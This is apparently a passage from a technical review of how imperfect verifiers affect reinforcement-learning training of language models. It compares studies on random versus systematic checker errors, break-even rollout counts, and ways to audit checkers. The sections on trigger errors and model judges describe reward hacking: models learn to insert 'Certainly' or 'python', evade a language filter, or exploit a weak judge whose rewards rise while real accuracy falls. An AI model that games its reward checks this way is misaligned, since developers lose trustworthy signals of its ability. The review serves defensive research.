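The ratios in the top row match the elapsed times for Lean and its learned substitute. Used alone, that substitute had a J of about 0.78 and produced a worse prover. In the middle row, checking was a small part of the work to begin with, so even a substitute that makes each kind of error only 1% of the time would lose more than it saves. In the bottom row, a checker that accepts 56% of right answers and 45% of wrong ones would be worth using. Such a checker is barely better than guessing, so a developer should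 have good evidence that its errors are random before relying on this result.

Rad and colleagues give a lower estimate of the training needed to make up for errors, 1/J times as many steps, because their formula follows the average update and leaves out the variation between rollouts. With that estimate, the three thresholds would be 0.68, 0.97 and 0.01.

### Do extra rollouts close the gap?

Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, tested this on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. They trained models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, setting each error rate to 0%, 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% or 50% and using 8, 16 or 32 rollouts per task. That made 108 runs per model, one for each combination. For the larger model, they summarised the final accuracies with this equation, where n is the number of rollouts per task:

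accuracy = 0.508 + 0.565f + 0.577m − 0.936f² − 1.052m² − 1.978fm + 0.0344 log₂ n

With 32 rollouts, the equation gives these accuracies:

| | No right answers rejected | 30% rejected | 50% rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No wrong answers accepted | 68% | 76% | 71% |
| 30% accepted | 77% | 67% | 49% |
| 50% accepted | 73% | 51% | 26% |

Going from 8 to 32 rollouts adds only 7 points, and Mitsuhashi and colleagues conclude that computing power can't replace a good checker. The evidence for this is weak. Their equation adds the same 3.4 points for each doubling of n whatever the error rates, so it can't show more rollouts closing the gap between a worse checker and a better one. A fourfold increase is also a small test, since by the 1/J² rule it would make up for a checker's errors only if J is at least 0.5. In a smaller experiment with a wider range of rollouts, 64 rollouts with a checker that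 made both kinds of error 30% of the time beat 4 rollouts with a perfect checker. The imperfect checker's J was 0.4, so by the rule it needed about six times as many rollouts as the perfect one, and it had 16 times as many.

Surprisingly, accuracy is highest when the checker accepts 30% of wrong answers. Mitsuhashi and colleagues suggest that some false positives help by keeping training varied, while false negatives always hurt. But their equation also predicts about 8 points higher accuracy with a checker that rejects 27% of right answers than with a perfect one. The equation's squared terms are close to −(f + m)², so the fitted accuracy depends almost entirely on J and peaks when J is about 0.7. If the true accuracy stayed level until J became small and then dropped sharply, fitting a curve of this shape would produce a false peak in the middle. The researchers also ran each setting only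 once, and they advise caution about the peak.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, used a larger model, with 8 billion parameters, and repeated their main runs three to six times. The model wrote short Python programs for problems from the MBPP collection, and its reward was the share of three tests that a program passed. In the main experiment, the researchers sometimes reversed every test result for a group of 16 rollouts. With no reversals, the trained model's programs passed 89.0% of tests on average. Reversing up to 20% of groups lowered that average by less than 1 point, reversing 30% lowered it by 2 points, and reversing 40% lowered it by 8. There were only 90 validation problems, and the confidence interval at 20% includes a loss of nearly 3 points.

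Reversing the advantages of a whole group is a milder error than misjudging single rollouts. A whole-group reversal turns each advantage A into −A, so if it happens with probability p, the average update is (1 − 2p) times the correct one. It has no effect on a group whose programs are all equally good, because their advantages are zero either way. An error on a single rollout does affect such a group. If 16 programs are all correct and the checker rejects one, that program gets an advantage of −3.9. In Plesner and colleagues' runs, reversing 10% of individual rollouts lowered the best score from 90.0% to 86.4%, while reversing 10% of groups lowered it to 89.1%.

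Real checkers often make the same mistake on several answers to one question. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, measured this in about 25,000 groups of eight answers to mathematics problems and found a correlation of 0.53 between errors in the same group. With correlation c, n rollouts average out errors only as well as

n / [1 + (n − 1)c]

independent ones. That is 1.7 for a group of eight and still only 1.8 for a group of 32. Some of the correlation may arise because hard questions produce more errors of every kind, and Xin didn't separate the two causes. If a matcher can't read square roots, though, it rejects every right answer to a question whose answer is √2, and generating more answers to that question achieves nothing.

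### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compared random errors with systematic ones, which depend on some feature of the answer. The team trained two models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, for which a program can always compute the right answer, and built faults into the checker. Both models answered about 20% of problems correctly before training. The table shows the percentage of new problems that each solved in one attempt after training.

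| Fault in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects right answers in one common format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts any number within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

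Systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning, because the models found ways to avoid them. In an extreme test, the checker rejected every response in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to confuse the language detector by repeating words. Both then improved at arithmetic, although the checker had at first rejected nearly all their correct answers.

The two trigger words affected the model differently because each encouraged a different habit. With "Certainly", the model learned to start with that word and then work through the sum as before. Once every response contained the word, they all got the same reward, so the model stopped improving but kept most of what it had learned. With "python", it learned to write a short program and then make up the output, since it couldn't run code. The checker rewarded this habit even though the answers were wrong, and the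 model lost its ability to do the sums.

Egashira and colleagues measure the difference with what they call conditional advantage. They take the responses that contain a trigger before training, work out the advantage each would have received from a perfect checker, and average the results. A positive value means that responses with the trigger are right more often than others. They trained one model for each of about 60 three-word triggers, including these four:

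| Trigger phrase | Share of responses before training | Conditional advantage | Share right after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

A phrase that tends to appear in right answers becomes more common as they do, and the model stops improving too early. A phrase that tends to appear in wrong answers can disappear if it is rare at first, as "let me verify" did. "Reason step by" was common enough at the start to become dominant, and the model ended up repeating its instructions instead of answering. Only about one response in eight contained that phrase at first, so a developer who looked only at the overall false positive rate would have had little warning.

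A checker with a lower error rate can do more harm. When the checker accepted nearby numbers on only one side of the right answer, it accepted fewer wrong answers than when it accepted them on both sides, but the models ended up worse. Egashira and colleagues suggest that the models learned from the one-sided rule to guess too high or too low. A fault that harms one model can also be harmless to another. One instruction-tuned model never wrote "python" in training, so with a checker whose fault involved that word, it learned almost as well as with a perfect checker.

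More training doesn't help in these cases because it gives the bad habit more time to spread. Using the true checker for some steps can help. Using it for one step in ten turned the plateaus into delays, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it for one step in two. In the bottom row of the break-even table, where ρ falls from 100 to 0.1, using the true checker for a tenth of the steps would still allow about 9 times as many rollouts as using it for every step. Using it for half would allow only twice as many.

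### Faults in real test suites

Those faults were artificial. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) studied faults that already exist in MBPP's tests. Each problem has about three original tests, and a later project, MBPP+, added about 105 more. Before training, roughly 15% of the programs that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 problems, five times with the original tests as the reward and five times with the extra tests. Zhang preregistered the main comparison, fixing the analysis before seeing the results.

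After 400 steps, the models trained on the original tests scored only 0.2 points lower on new problems, and the analysis ruled out a loss of more than about 0.75 points. But their training reward was 8.4 points higher, so a developer who used it to measure ability would have been misled. The share of rewarded programs that were wrong did not grow. Zhang doubled the number of steps in two other model families and again saw no growth, although the test could have missed a modest rise in one of them.

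These persistent false positives probably did so little damage because they had no common trigger. Writing "Certainly" earned a reward on every sum, whereas a bug that the tests for one problem miss earns nothing on the next. The untrained models already wrote the same kinds of wrong program, and training did not turn any of them into a trick that worked across problems. Zhang tested only small models on short problems, and a larger model might find a weakness that many test suites share.

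Model judges can have such a weakness. When Plesner and colleagues replaced the tests with a 30-billion-parameter model that predicted their results, the best score was 87.1%. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the best score was 70.4%, and the score then fell while the judge's rewards kept rising. Both judges recognised over 90% of passing tests, so the small judge's problem was not that it rejected too many right answers. Each result comes from a single run.

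### Which kind of error does more harm?

Rad and colleagues found false positives worse, and Mitsuhashi and colleagues found false negatives worse. Much of the disagreement could come from how often the models were right. The break-even calculation assumed a success rate of one half and equal error rates. Without those assumptions, if a share p of attempts is right, the checker accepts a share q = f + Jp of all attempts, and the number of rollouts needed, compared with a perfect checker, is

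q(1 − q) / [J² p(1 − p)]

The table applies this to the two checkers with a J of 0.3 that Rad and colleagues tested.

| Attempts that are right | Checker rejects 70% of right answers | Checker accepts 70% of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | 3.7 times as many rollouts | 19 times |
| 50% | 5.7 times | 5.7 times |
| 87% | 19 times | 3.7 times |

False positives do more harm when right answers are rare, because they bury the right answers among accepted wrong ones. As right answers become common, false negatives matter more, because most rejections are then false and a rejection is weak evidence that an answer was wrong. Rad and colleagues' model began at 12.8% right answers, where the formula makes false positives far more harmful, and it did learn less with false positives than with false negatives. Their theory also predicts that false negatives do more harm late in training. The share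 of wrong answers then falls in inverse proportion to the square of the number of steps without false negatives, but only in inverse proportion to the number of steps with them. A developer might therefore want a strict checker at the start of a run and a more lenient one near the end.

Mitsuhashi and colleagues have only thin evidence that false negatives are worse. In their equation for the larger model, the two kinds of error have almost the same effect. The smaller model, which was right less often, loses 14 points when half of wrong answers are accepted and 10 when half of right ones are rejected. This contradicts their conclusion but agrees with the table.

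Plesner and colleagues also varied the two error rates separately, but they point out that their experiment can't compare the effects of the two errors. They applied each kind of error to a whole group at once. If the checker rejects every right program in a group, all the rewards are 0, and if it accepts every wrong one, all the rewards are 1. The group provides no learning signal in either case, so both errors have the same effect on training.

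Whether more training can make up for systematic errors depends on how the model can respond to them. If the checker accepts a certain kind of wrong answer, the model can learn to produce more of them. If it rejects right answers because of their formatting, the model can learn to format them differently. But the model can't avoid rejections that depend on the question. Gupta and Joshi describe a checker without reference answers that rejected 49% of right answers to the hardest quarter of problems but only 0.6% of those to the easiest. Errors like these remove training signal from the problems on which the model has most left to learn.

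### What to measure before trusting a checker

A developer can estimate J by running both checkers on the same answers from the model that will be trained. With 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones, an estimate of 0.7 has a margin of error of about 0.1. That is precise enough if the break-even value is 0.10. If the break-even value is 0.99, the cheap checker would have to judge about 210 right and 210 wrong answers without a mistake before the developer could be 95% confident that its J was high enough.

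The same answers can show whether the errors are random. Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem before training and compared the original tests' verdicts with the extra tests'. The share of accepted programs that failed the extra tests predicted on which problems training would later reward wrong programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Half of all the wrongly rewarded programs came from 18 of the 250 problems, so most of the repair work would be limited to a few test suites. Some of the extra tests were faulty too. Of the 2,821 programs that passed the original tests in training and failed the extra ones, Zhang's audit confirmed that only 48% were wrong.

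A developer can look for triggers by listing phrases and formats that are more common among the checker's false positives than among other answers, then calculating each one's conditional advantage. A common feature with a negative conditional advantage is the most urgent to fix. This method can't reveal a trigger the model hasn't produced yet, so the developer needs to repeat the measurements as the model changes. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. If it rejected 5% of right answers from both models, J would fall from 0.63 to 0.12. By the 1/J² rule, training would then need about 70 times as many rollouts as with a perfect checker, up from 2.5 times.
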